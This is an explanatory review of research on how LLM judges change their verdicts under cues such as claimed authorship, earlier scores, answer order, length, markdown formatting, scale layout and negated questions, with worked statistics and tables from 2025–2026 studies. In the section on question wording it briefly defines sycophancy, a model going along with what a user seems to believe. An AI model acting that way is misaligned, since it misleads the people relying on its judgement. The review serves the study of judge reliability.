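# How framing and surface cues shift language model judgements of code and text

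## What a language model judge is and how a cue's effect is measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. People mostly use these models to write answers, summaries and code, but increasingly they also use them to assess what a person or another model has written. A language model asked to score, compare or classify a piece of text or code is an LLM judge.

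LLM judges are appealing because human raters are slow and expensive, and no simple program can tell whether a summary is fair or a reply is helpful. But an LLM judge can change its verdict on an unchanged item, for example when a added line says that a junior developer wrote the code or that an earlier check gave the answer 2 out of 5. A cue is a feature of the input that an experimenter varies while the quality of the judged item stays fixed.

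### Scores, choices and classifications

Some judges give a score, and the scales vary widely. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had models mark single answers from 0 to 5 against a written rubric, with 4.0 as the pass mark. A prompt printed in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) requires a whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation, and lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness as the qualities to consider.

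Other judges choose between two answers to the same question and reply A, B or, if the prompt allows it, tie. Still others give a yes/no classification. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to label code snippets as safe or vulnerable, and to add a location and an explanation of at most ten words.

Scores and choices are not interchangeable. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models 29 pairs of good answers and collected both choices and scores for each pair. On a ten-point scale, the scores within a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet on many questions both models picked a winner quite consistently. A cue that barely moves scores could therefore still change many choices between close answers.

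Public leaderboards for AI models rely heavily on LLM judges. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, for example, rank models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed reference model. Developers also train new models on judges' preferences, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists as learning from AI feedback. Scores are more useful than preferences when the absolute quality of an answer matters, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives rubric-based grading and feedback to students as examples. According to Kapetanovic and colleagues, judges in commercial systems moderate content, decide whether a draft needs another revision and arbitrate between AI agents.

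In code review, the cues arrive with the code. Tools such as PR-Agent and CodeRabbit use a language model to look for bugs and security problems in proposed changes. Shahriar and colleagues point out that these tools include the contributor's title and description in the prompt alongside the code.

### Three effects first found in people

Psychologists ran experiments of this kind on people decades ago, and researchers have borrowed their vocabulary.

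Kapetanovic and colleagues start from the best-known anchoring experiment, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. An LLM judge shows an anchoring effect when showing it an earlier score or verdict changes its own verdict.

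A framing effect in an LLM judge is a change of verdict that comes from how the prompt describes the task or its consequences. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) tested framing in people in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asking them to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 people read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saved nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 people read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die under the second. In this group, 22% chose the first programme.

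A halo effect is a change of verdict that comes from an impression of the author. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same Belgian lecturer, who acted warm in one and cold in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating and disliked his accent. When asked afterwards, most students denied that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings. Nisbett and Wilson also describe an earlier study by Landy and Sigall, closer to what an LLM judge does, in which male students gave an essay higher marks when they believed that an attractive woman had written it.

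The borrowed names describe a pattern between a language model's inputs and outputs, and do not establish that the model produces those outputs by the same process as a person.

### The paired test

All of the human experiments above compared separate groups, because someone who has just read about 200 lives saved will recognise the same problem when it is reworded as 400 deaths. A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next unless the developer supplies it, so an experimenter can give the same judge the same item twice and change only the cue. This paired test removes a large source of uncertainty, because differences between groups of items or judges cannot explain the result.

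The experimenter first makes sure that the item stays the same in every condition. If another model wrote the answers, it writes them once and every condition reuses the stored text. Nisbett and Wilson needed an extra check because their lecturer behaved differently in the two films. They showed the films without sound to another 34 students, whose ratings of his looks barely differed between the two versions. This ruled out the possibility that he had simply smiled more when acting warm. The choice of items also matters. Kapetanovic and colleagues used 20 texts of moderate to good quality, which left room for scores to rise or fall.

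The next step is to vary the cue, ideally changing nothing else in the prompt. Shahriar and colleagues used a fixed template with a single blank, which they filled with, for instance, a description of a principal security engineer or of a newly hired junior developer. They also wrote two versions of each type of cue, in case a result depended on one phrase. Changing only one thing can be difficult. Kapetanovic and colleagues compared a prompt that called the answer a revision with one that also gave an earlier score, but the second prompt included an attempt number too. They acknowledge that the difference between the two conditions therefore does not isolate the effect of the score.

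When a judge chooses between two answers, the experimenter must also control for order, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. Suppose the cue is the label "written by an expert". The experimenter puts the label on answer A and then on answer B, and shows each version in both orders, which makes four prompts per pair. Averaging over the four separates the label's effect from the effect of position and from any real difference in quality.

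A neutral baseline is the judge's result on the same items with no cue present, and it shows which cue causes a difference. For example, a judge might catch 70% of flawed programs when the label names a junior developer and 50% when it names a senior one. The 20-point gap alone doesn't show which label changed the result. If the judge catches 70% with no label, the senior label lowers detection and the junior label has no effect. If it catches 50% with no label, the junior label raises detection and the senior label has no effect.

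Finally, the experimenter sends exactly the same prompt again. This step is easy to skip, and a good deal hangs on it.

### How often verdicts change with no cue at all

Language models pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most likely next word, it often gives different outputs for the same prompt. Rerun noise is the share of verdicts that change when the model gets exactly the same prompt again.

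Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on three standard benchmarks, at temperature zero and with the model version held constant. Depending on the judge and the benchmark, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts differed between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge in the study, changed 4.9% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard. Ayyagari suspects the cause is rounding differences that arise when servers process many requests together, but did not test this. Verdicts vary more at higher temperatures. Earlier studies summarised in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70% of the time at temperature one.

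Published noise figures are hard to compare because authors calculate them differently. Suppose a judge picks A in nine runs out of ten and B in the other. Ayyagari counts the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which is 9 pairs out of 45, or 20%. Yagubyan counts the share of runs that differ from the majority, which is 10%. Yagubyan's main figure, an average of 13.6% at temperature one, also comes from trials in which the order of the two answers was shuffled, so some of it may reflect position rather than noise.

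Noise also depends heavily on the items. In Ayyagari's main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared newer models with an old version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard and changed only 0.13% of its verdicts. In a pilot, it compared two closely related Gemini models and changed 2.9%, though the pilot also collected verdicts in a different format, which may explain part of the difference. Verdicts change between reruns when the two answers are close in quality, and a cue is presumably also most likely to change the verdict in those cases. I would therefore distrust any study that takes its noise estimate from another benchmark.

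A placebo is a useful refinement. *Jagged Judges* (2026) sends each prompt ten times unchanged and ten times with a meaningless random string added, and also reverses the order of the opposing arguments. Excluding order reversal, it reports changes of 2–9% for leading judges. If a cue changes no more verdicts than a random string does, the test has not shown that the cue's meaning has an effect.

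### What to count

The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes when the cue changes. It suits choices and classifications. For judges that give scores, the usual measure is the mean score shift, which is the average score with the cue minus the average without it. When a system turns scores into decisions, a larger score shift does not always mean a higher flip rate. With a pass mark of 4.0, an answer whose score drops from 4.1 to 3.9 now fails, while one that drops from 3.4 to 2.4 would have failed anyway.

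A study can also have less data than its number of scores suggests. Kapetanovic and colleagues collected 185,271 valid scores, but for only 20 texts. Thousands of repeated calls on one text show precisely how a judge treats that text, but they don't show how it would treat another. The researchers therefore computed their margins of error by resampling the texts rather than the calls.

When the right answer is known, researchers can also measure recall, the share of flawed items that the judge flags, and the false positive rate, the share of sound items that it flags. For example, a judge might flag 60 of 100 flawed programs and 20 of 100 sound ones without a cue, and 75 of the flawed ones with it. If it still flags only 20 sound programs, the cue has improved its discrimination, which is how well it separates flawed items from sound ones. If it now flags 35 sound programs, the cue has probably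 lowered its threshold, the amount of evidence it needs before it calls something flawed. Signal detection theory has formulas for both discrimination and threshold. Recall rises by 15 points in both cases, so a test set that contains only flawed programs isn't enough to distinguish them.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a judge reviews 100 programs twice, first with no cue and then with a line that names a junior developer as the author.

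| | Flagged with the cue | Passed with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged without the cue | 34 | 6 |
| Passed without the cue | 10 | 50 |

The judge flags 40 of 100 programs without the cue and 44 with it, a net shift of 4 percentage points. But 16 verdicts changed, with 10 programs becoming flagged and 6 no longer flagged, so the flip rate is 16%. The net shift is smaller because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

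Now suppose that the experimenter resends the neutral prompt and 8 of the 100 verdicts change. About half of the 16 flips would then be expected even without the cue. Subtracting 8 from 16 gives only a rough estimate of what the cue added, since noise and the cue can push the verdict on the same program in opposite directions and cancel out. The net shift of 4 also looks weaker as evidence, because noise alone could easily produce it. Flips from reruns balance on average, but any particular 8 will often fall unevenly, just as eight coin tosses split 6 to 2 or worse about 29% of the time.

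McNemar's test formalizes this reasoning. It ignores the 84 programs whose verdict stayed the same and checks whether the 16 flips lean further to one side than chance would allow. If the cue had no overall direction, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. The exact version of the test adds up the probabilities of every split at least as lopsided as 10 to 6, in either direction, and gives a p-value of 0.45, which is no evidence of a directional effect. With 16 flips, the split would have to be at least 13 to 3 for the p-value to fall below the customary 0.05. Detecting a small effect therefore takes many items. The same proportions in 1,000 programs, with 100 flips one way and 60 the other, would give a p-value of about 0.002.

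A cue can change verdicts and still produce a high p-value on McNemar's test, because the test measures only whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other. When Shahriar and colleagues changed the author from a principal security engineer to a junior developer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict from safe to vulnerable on 12 flawed snippets and from vulnerable to safe on 15, a net difference of 3. They conclude that two opposing halo effects nearly cancel. That could be right, but the 27 changes are about 6% of the 435 flawed snippets, and Ayyagari saw a similar rate in an earlier Sonnet model just from rerunning it, though on a different task. The repeat runs that Shahriar and colleagues describe measure how much the gap in recall varies, not how many individual verdicts would have changed even with the same author.

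### Why a changed verdict may not be an error

A shift much larger than the noise shows that the judge used the cue, but not whether it should have. If junior developers do write more vulnerable code, knowing that one of them wrote the code is a reason to check it more closely, and an earlier scan that found a problem is a stronger reason.

The human experiments largely ruled out this defence. Participants watched the wheel spin and could see that its number had nothing to do with Africa, and the two descriptions of the disease programmes were logically equivalent. Experiments on LLM judges often do not rule it out. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew their earlier scores at random, so the scores carried no information about the answers, but the prompt presented them as genuine and the judge had no way of knowing otherwise. A judge that lowers its mark in response is not independent, which matters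 a great deal if the system's designers are relying on independence. It is less clear that the judge has reasoned badly from what it was told. Kapetanovic and colleagues themselves cite research on human raters in which seeing an earlier score sometimes helps. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with one of their framing cues, since checking that code follows guidelines and searching for violations are different tasks.

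Shahriar and colleagues propose a way to distinguish sensible use of a cue from bias. They argue that closer inspection of sound code should find nothing wrong, so a cue that only prompts more care should raise recall without changing the false positive rate. I think this is a good test of whether the judge looked more carefully, but too strict as a test of whether it made a mistake. Some code remains ambiguous even after careful inspection. A reviewer who rightly believes that one group's code is riskier will flag more of that group's ambiguous code, and some of it will turn out to be sound. To call a shift in judgement an error, we need to know how informative the cue is about the code and whether the judge's task allowed it to use that information.

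## Order, length and layout of the answers and the scoring scale

LLM judges that compare two answers can be swayed by which comes first and which is longer. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions still used to test judges, and reported that LLM judges favoured longer answers and answers in a particular position. Other early studies, summarised in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), found that GPT-4 tended to choose the longer of two answers of similar quality. Earlier work reviewed in *Reliability without Validity* found that swapping the order of the two answers changed between 25% and 50% of verdicts.

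### Which answer comes first

Answer order affects some recent judges much more than others. *Reliability without Validity* reports the effect of swapping the order for 17 judges in spring 2026, on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the judges changed 9.9% of their verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 3.8% and 2.2%, while GPT-4o-mini changed 12.7% and 38.0%.

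Some of these flips are rerun noise, which can be roughly estimated from repeat runs in the same tests. On MT-Bench, two identical runs of Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on about 4% of pairs, and swapping the answers had no visible effect beyond that noise. GPT-5.4-mini flipped on 13.7% of pairs after a swap and on about 11% without one. Qwen 3 8B flipped on 18.9% after a swap but on at most 1% without one, so nearly all of its flips came from the order. A developer who checked only whether judges repeated their verdicts would have rated it the most reliable of the 17.

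These figures come from a single prompt, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. Small models can do much worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B.

Order matters most when the answers are close in quality, according to the research reviewed in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Identical answers seem to be an exception. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five judges pairs of identical answers and found almost no preference for either position. Yet in *Reliability without Validity*, the choices of one of those judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, were 12.5 percentage points away from an even split between positions on real MT-Bench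 pairs. A judge can easily recognise two identical texts and call a tie, so testing with identical answers probably misses the pairs that order affects most.

### Whether stronger judges solve the problem

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared two ways of upgrading a judge. They moved to larger Qwen3 models, from 1.7 billion up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and through four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. They tested the effects of answer order and length using LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal.

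Swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 model and between 11.7% and 14.7% for the MiniMax models. To test length, Yang and colleagues padded answers with fixed, harmless text. Their measure of length bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for MiniMax.

However, moving to a larger or newer model did not bring steady gains. Accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 61.7% with the 4-billion model, but reached only 67.8% with the 32-billion model. No MiniMax release was reliably more accurate than the one before it, and the newest, M2.7, had the highest flip rate of the four.

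Across all eight judges, accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.957. This correlation is partly automatic, because a judge that picks a different winner after a swap must be wrong in one of the two orders. Yang and colleagues also don't report how often verdicts change between identical runs, which would give a baseline for these flip rates. In *Reliability without Validity*, two identical runs of M2.7 disagreed on roughly 11% of pairs, so much of M2.7's 14.7% flip rate could be noise.

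### Length and layout

A judge that often picks the longer answer may be picking the better one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) therefore measures accuracy separately for pairs in which the better answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. If a judge is right 80% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second, its length bias is 20 points.

*Reliability without Validity* correlated each verdict on MT-Bench with the difference in length between the answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which suggests that length now has almost no effect. Soumik reached a different conclusion with some of the same models. He had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers to nearly three times their length without adding facts, then asked judges to compare each expanded answer with the original. A score of +1 means that the judge always chose the longer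 version, and −1 means that it always chose the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter version at −0.12.

Both results can be right. Ordinary answers differ in content as well as length, and the content may usually decide the verdict. In Soumik's test the content barely differed, so even a mild preference for length could decide it. The near-zero correlation therefore doesn't rule out length bias between answers of similar quality, which developers often see when they compare two good models.

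Layout had a larger effect in the same experiments. Soumik gave judges the same content as plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. On the same scale, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Good formatting can make a text easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is large, though two people are too few to show what readers generally prefer.

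### When length is a fair sign of quality

Length is a fair sign of quality when the extra words contain something the reader needs. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and all five judges rightly preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes a 2024 analysis that concluded longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

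But the same review describes GPT-4 judges choosing long answers to trivial calculations even when those answers were wrong. Judges should mark down a long answer if the user asked for one sentence, or if the extra material is irrelevant or false.

Without knowing the reader, it is harder to call a preference for padded answers an error. Soumik treats a tie as the correct verdict because the longer version adds no facts, but a beginner may benefit from a slower explanation of the same facts. Yang and colleagues' fixed padding text is a clearer test, since a generic string added to every answer is unlikely to help anyone.

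### The scoring scale

A judge that scores one answer at a time chooses from a list of possible scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) changed how that list was presented while keeping the answer the same. Their standard prompt described scores from 1 to 5 in ascending order. They then reversed or shuffled the descriptions, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. Separately, they added a reference answer, a sample answer with a score attached.

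The study used three kinds of measure. Stability measures how far scores move from those under the standard prompt, reported as a flip rate and an average change in points. Accuracy is the correlation with trusted scores, which came from people on two of the four datasets and from GPT-4.1 on the others. Scoring tendency is how often the judge gives each score. The table shows stability and accuracy for the strongest and weakest of the five judges on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers that people had scored.

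| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o: flip rate | GPT-4o: average change | GPT-4o: correlation with people | Qwen3-8B: flip rate | Qwen3-8B: average change | Qwen3-8B: correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.567 | – | – | 0.509 |
| Scores listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 0.29 | 0.584 | 46.2% | 0.53 | 0.522 |
| Scores in random order | 22.6% | 0.27 | 0.595 | 34.9% | 0.40 | 0.483 |
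| Letters E to A | 18.2% | 0.21 | 0.563 | 30.5% | 0.35 | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.19 | 0.575 | 33.0% | 0.38 | 0.481 |

Most changes were of a single point. Listing the scores from 5 to 1 changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores, yet the new scores matched human scores slightly better. Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional formats for this reason, but the gains are small and differ between models and datasets. They also don't report how often scores change when the same prompt is rerun. Such changes could account for a good part of the smaller flip rates.

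DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score to more than half of the answers under the standard prompt. Its overall spread of scores stayed much the same under these rewordings, as did that of every other judge except Qwen3-8B.

Reference answers had a larger effect. Adding one with full marks changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen Bench and improved accuracy, presumably because it showed the judge what a good answer looks like. The high flip rate doesn't indicate a fault, since the reference gave the judge useful information about the task. When the reference had a score of 1 to 4, several judges gave scores closer to that number. Li and colleagues wrote a new reference to match each score, so the experiment can't show whether the text or the number caused this shift.

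Reversing a list also doesn't fully isolate the effect of position, because it moves every score at once. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) used ten orders of a five-point scale, with each score appearing twice in every position. A judge with no position bias would pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 27.8% of the time, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions almost evenly.

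When a prompt asked for several scores at once, such as coherence and relevance, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by as much as 0.8 points out of 5.

Xu and colleagues then ranked four answers to each question, once with the standard order of scores and once by averaging over the ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of questions. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, since a single order gives mostly whole-number scores and an average over ten gives finer ones.

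### Judging both orders

The usual correction for answer order is to judge every pair twice, with the answers swapped, and average the results. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one on 100 questions, and the new model's answer is better on 75. One judge always picks the first answer. A second judge is correct on the 60 easy pairs, 45 of which favour the new model, but picks the first answer in the 40 close pairs.

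| | New model's wins when shown first | Wins when shown second | Average | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that always picks the first answer | 100 | 0 | 50 | 75 |
| Judge that picks the first answer in close pairs | 85 | 45 | 65 | 75 |

Averaging removes the unfair advantage in both cases, but it can't replace the missing judgement. The first judge's result therefore gives no information about the models, and the second judge's result understates the difference between them. Corrected win rates shift towards 50% whenever a judge relies on order.

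*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a variant that records a tie when the two verdicts disagree. Soumik found that this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, where one answer is always clearly better, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. He rightly concludes that the rule discards correct verdicts, but when the judge picks a different winner in each order, only one of its two verdicts is correct, so picking a winner at random would be just as accurate on those pairs.

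Swapping the order of the answers can't correct a preference for a feature of the answer itself. A judge that favours markdown will choose the formatted answer in both orders and so appear consistent. If the two orders give different verdicts, we still can't tell whether order or noise caused the difference. *DIAL* (2026) offers a statistical alternative that first estimates the order effect, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring the judges' verdicts closer to people's preferences.

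The equivalent correction for scoring scales is to average the judge's scores over several orders of the scale. Xu and colleagues found that three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with people that ten orders gave, while repeating one order ten times gave only 8%. Telling the judge to ignore the order, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests for pairs of answers, barely changed the bias in score positions.

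### Controlling for length

One correction for length is to cut all answers to the same size, but this can remove the content that made an answer better. Another is to ask the judge to penalise unnecessary length, which still leaves the judge to decide what is unnecessary. AlpacaEval uses a statistical correction that Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. It estimates how often each model would win if the two answers were equally long. This makes it harder for a model to climb the leaderboard by writing more, but it can also remove credit for useful detail, because it adjusts for the number of words without considering what they contribute.

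*One Bias After Another* (2026) removed the length signal from reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, with mixed results on school mathematics problems. AllenAI-Llama-8B had been worse at recognising correct answers when they were long. The correction raised its accuracy on those from 56.2% to 75.5% and left its accuracy on short correct answers about the same. DeBERTa, an older model, had favoured long answers. The correction removed that bias but left it no better than guessing, as its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6% when the correct answer was long and from 49.5% to 45.8% when it was short.

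Developers also need to recheck their corrections whenever they replace the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), moving from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59% of the research proposals in the top 30%. The newer version gave 93% of all proposals the same score, so there were very few score differences for any correction to adjust.

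## Wording of the question and the opinion of the person asking

The question itself can shift a judge's verdict, as can the order of the answers or the rating scale. A developer screening comments can ask the judge whether each one is toxic or whether each one is acceptable. A user asking for feedback on a poem may mention disliking it.

### Why a negated question is the cleanest test

The answer to "Is this toxic?" settles the answer to "Is this non-toxic?", so a judge that answers yes to both about the same text has made a mistake. The experimenter can tell this without knowing whether the text is toxic. The test also gives a minimum error rate. If a judge contradicts itself on 6% of pairs, one of the two verdicts in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 3% of all its verdicts are wrong.

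Many other changes to a prompt add information that a judge could reasonably use. For example, a user who calls an answer wrong may know something that the judge doesn't. *BASIL* (2025) raises this objection to studies of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what a user seems to believe or want.

*FramingQA* (2026) tests questions with a built-in assumption that favours either the correct answer or a wrong one. These questions also come in plain and negated forms. The assumption is a claim, so a model might reasonably treat it as information from the person asking.

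Testing for framing effects by negating the question has its own problems. A model may contradict itself because it missed the "not" rather than because the wording swayed it. Also, a text can be neither "rude" nor "polite", so a model that answers no to both hasn't necessarily contradicted itself.

### Fourteen judges and two forms of each question

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges both forms of a question on four tasks. One task was jailbreak detection, which means checking whether a model has given real help with something it should have refused.

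| Task | Items | Plain question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1,000 | Is the answer truthful? | Is it not truthful? |
| Jailbreak detection | 300 | Did the response provide concrete guidance towards a prohibited goal? | Did it avoid such guidance? |
| Toxicity | 1,000 | Is the text toxic? | Is it non-toxic? |
| Grammar | 1,000 | Is the text grammatically correct? | Is it grammatically incorrect? |

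Each judge wrote a one-sentence reason and then answered yes or no. Inconsistency is the share of items on which the judge gave the same answer to the question and its negation. This equals the flip rate after the answers to the negated question are reversed.

The second measure is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes. A consistent judge answers yes to exactly one question in every pair, so half of its answers are yes. Hwang and colleagues subtract 50% from the judge's share of yes answers, so a positive result means it leans towards yes. The result equals half the difference between the share of pairs with two yeses and the share with two noes.

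| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average inconsistency | Lean towards yes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 10.2% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 7.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.4% | −3.5 |
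| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 41.1% | 7.4% | 22.6% | 23.7% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% | +0.2 |

Tossing a coin would give inconsistent answers on 50% of items. Llama 3.2 1B did worse because it often gave the same answer whichever question it received. Larger models generally did much better, but Qwen 2.5 14B was inconsistent on 70.9% of the toxicity items, compared with only 5.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Hwang and colleagues don't explain this result.

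The paper measures rerun noise only for GPT-5-mini. Running each prompt three times gave differing verdicts on 0.8% of items, so noise accounts for little of that model's 5.7%. GPT-5's similar figure probably isn't mostly noise either, but the paper gives no baseline for it. The difference between the two models is less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small to be meaningful. The gap between them on jailbreaks is larger, but it comes from only 32 contradictions against 20.

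Jailbreak detection had the highest average inconsistency across the 14 judges, and its two questions are also the furthest from being exact opposites. A vague response arguably neither provides concrete guidance nor avoids it. In one example, the request was for help designing a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. GPT-5 answered that the response provided guidance, citing specific design elements. When asked the negated question, it answered that the same response avoided guidance because the description contained no concrete steps. The two answers contradict each other, but the case is borderline. The toxicity and grammar questions are closer to true opposites, and GPT-5 contradicted itself on 2.1% of the toxicity items and 4.7% of the grammar items.

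### Leaning towards yes or no

Survey researchers have long studied acquiescence. According to one estimate, people agree about 10% more often than they should when a question invites agreement, which is why survey design guides warn against asking "do you agree?".

Hwang and colleagues report that Llama models lean towards yes and GPT models towards no. The leans look tiny, but consistent pairs pull the measure towards zero, so the contradictions alone show them more clearly. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 156 of the 3,300 items. The published figures imply that it answered no twice on about 124 of these and yes twice on about 32. For Llama 3.3 70B, they imply roughly 60 double noes and 220 double yeses, and both models' splits are unlikely to be due to chance.

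The smallest Llama model, by contrast, contradicted itself on around 2,100 items but gave only about a dozen more double yeses than double noes, which is no evidence that it leans towards either answer. Its acquiescence score of +0.2 also shows why acquiescence alone is a poor measure of reliability, since thousands of contradictions can cancel out.

A model that leans towards answering no has a high threshold for confirming whatever property the question names. Given a borderline comment, the model answers no to "Is this toxic?" and the comment stays up. It also answers no to "Is this non-toxic?", so a filter built on that question would remove the comment. Whether the lean makes the model strict or lenient therefore depends on which question the developer chose.

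*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) appears to contradict the result for Llama. Braun gave five models legal texts in English, German and Polish and varied how they could answer. The neutral prompt offered two labels, such as "valid" and "void". Other prompts asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was valid. In English, GPT-4o chose the second label for 1,265 of 3,394 texts under the neutral prompt, but answered no for 2,145 when the question named only the first label. The other four models also shifted towards no. Braun concludes that models lean towards no in English, whether no signals agreement or disagreement, and finds no clear pattern in German or Polish.

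Braun's counts for the "disagree" question don't support this conclusion. Answering no to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so the number of noes should be compared with how often the model chose "valid" under the neutral prompt. GPT-4o chose the first label 2,129 times under that prompt but answered no to the "disagree" question only 1,476 times, fewer than consistency would require. Braun instead compared the 1,476 noes with the 1,265 choices of the second label and counted an increase.

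The "agree" and "disagree" questions form a pair much like the ones in Hwang and colleagues' test, so the same measure applies.

| Model | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Share of yes answers across both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 49% |

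On this measure, four of the five models lean towards yes and GPT-4o leans very slightly towards no, which agrees with Hwang and colleagues. The size of the yes lean is less certain, because Llama 3.3 70B answered yes to "disagree" for 92% of the texts, and some of those answers may come from misreading the question. The models did choose the first label less often with the plain yes/no question than with the neutral prompt, but the neutral prompt always listed that label first, so a preference for the first option could have inflated the baseline.

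*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also finds that some models lean toward yes and others toward no. Its scoring rule exposes this lean by computing accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no, then reporting the lower of the two. A model that always answers yes gets zero, whereas ordinary accuracy would give it 90% on a test set where nine out of ten correct answers are yes.

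### Different wordings of the same instruction

Developers rarely negate a question by accident, but they often reword instructions in ways that seem harmless. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how such rewording affects 25 language model judges, none of them from OpenAI. Each judge saw 880 items from four tasks, each item under two wordings. One pair of wordings was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Fact-check the statement below", with yes and no meaning the same in both.

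The researchers also repeated identical prompts to measure how often a judge agrees with itself when the wording stays the same. They calculated the effect of rewording as how far agreement between two wordings fell below that baseline.

| Task | Items | Possible answers | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 250 | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
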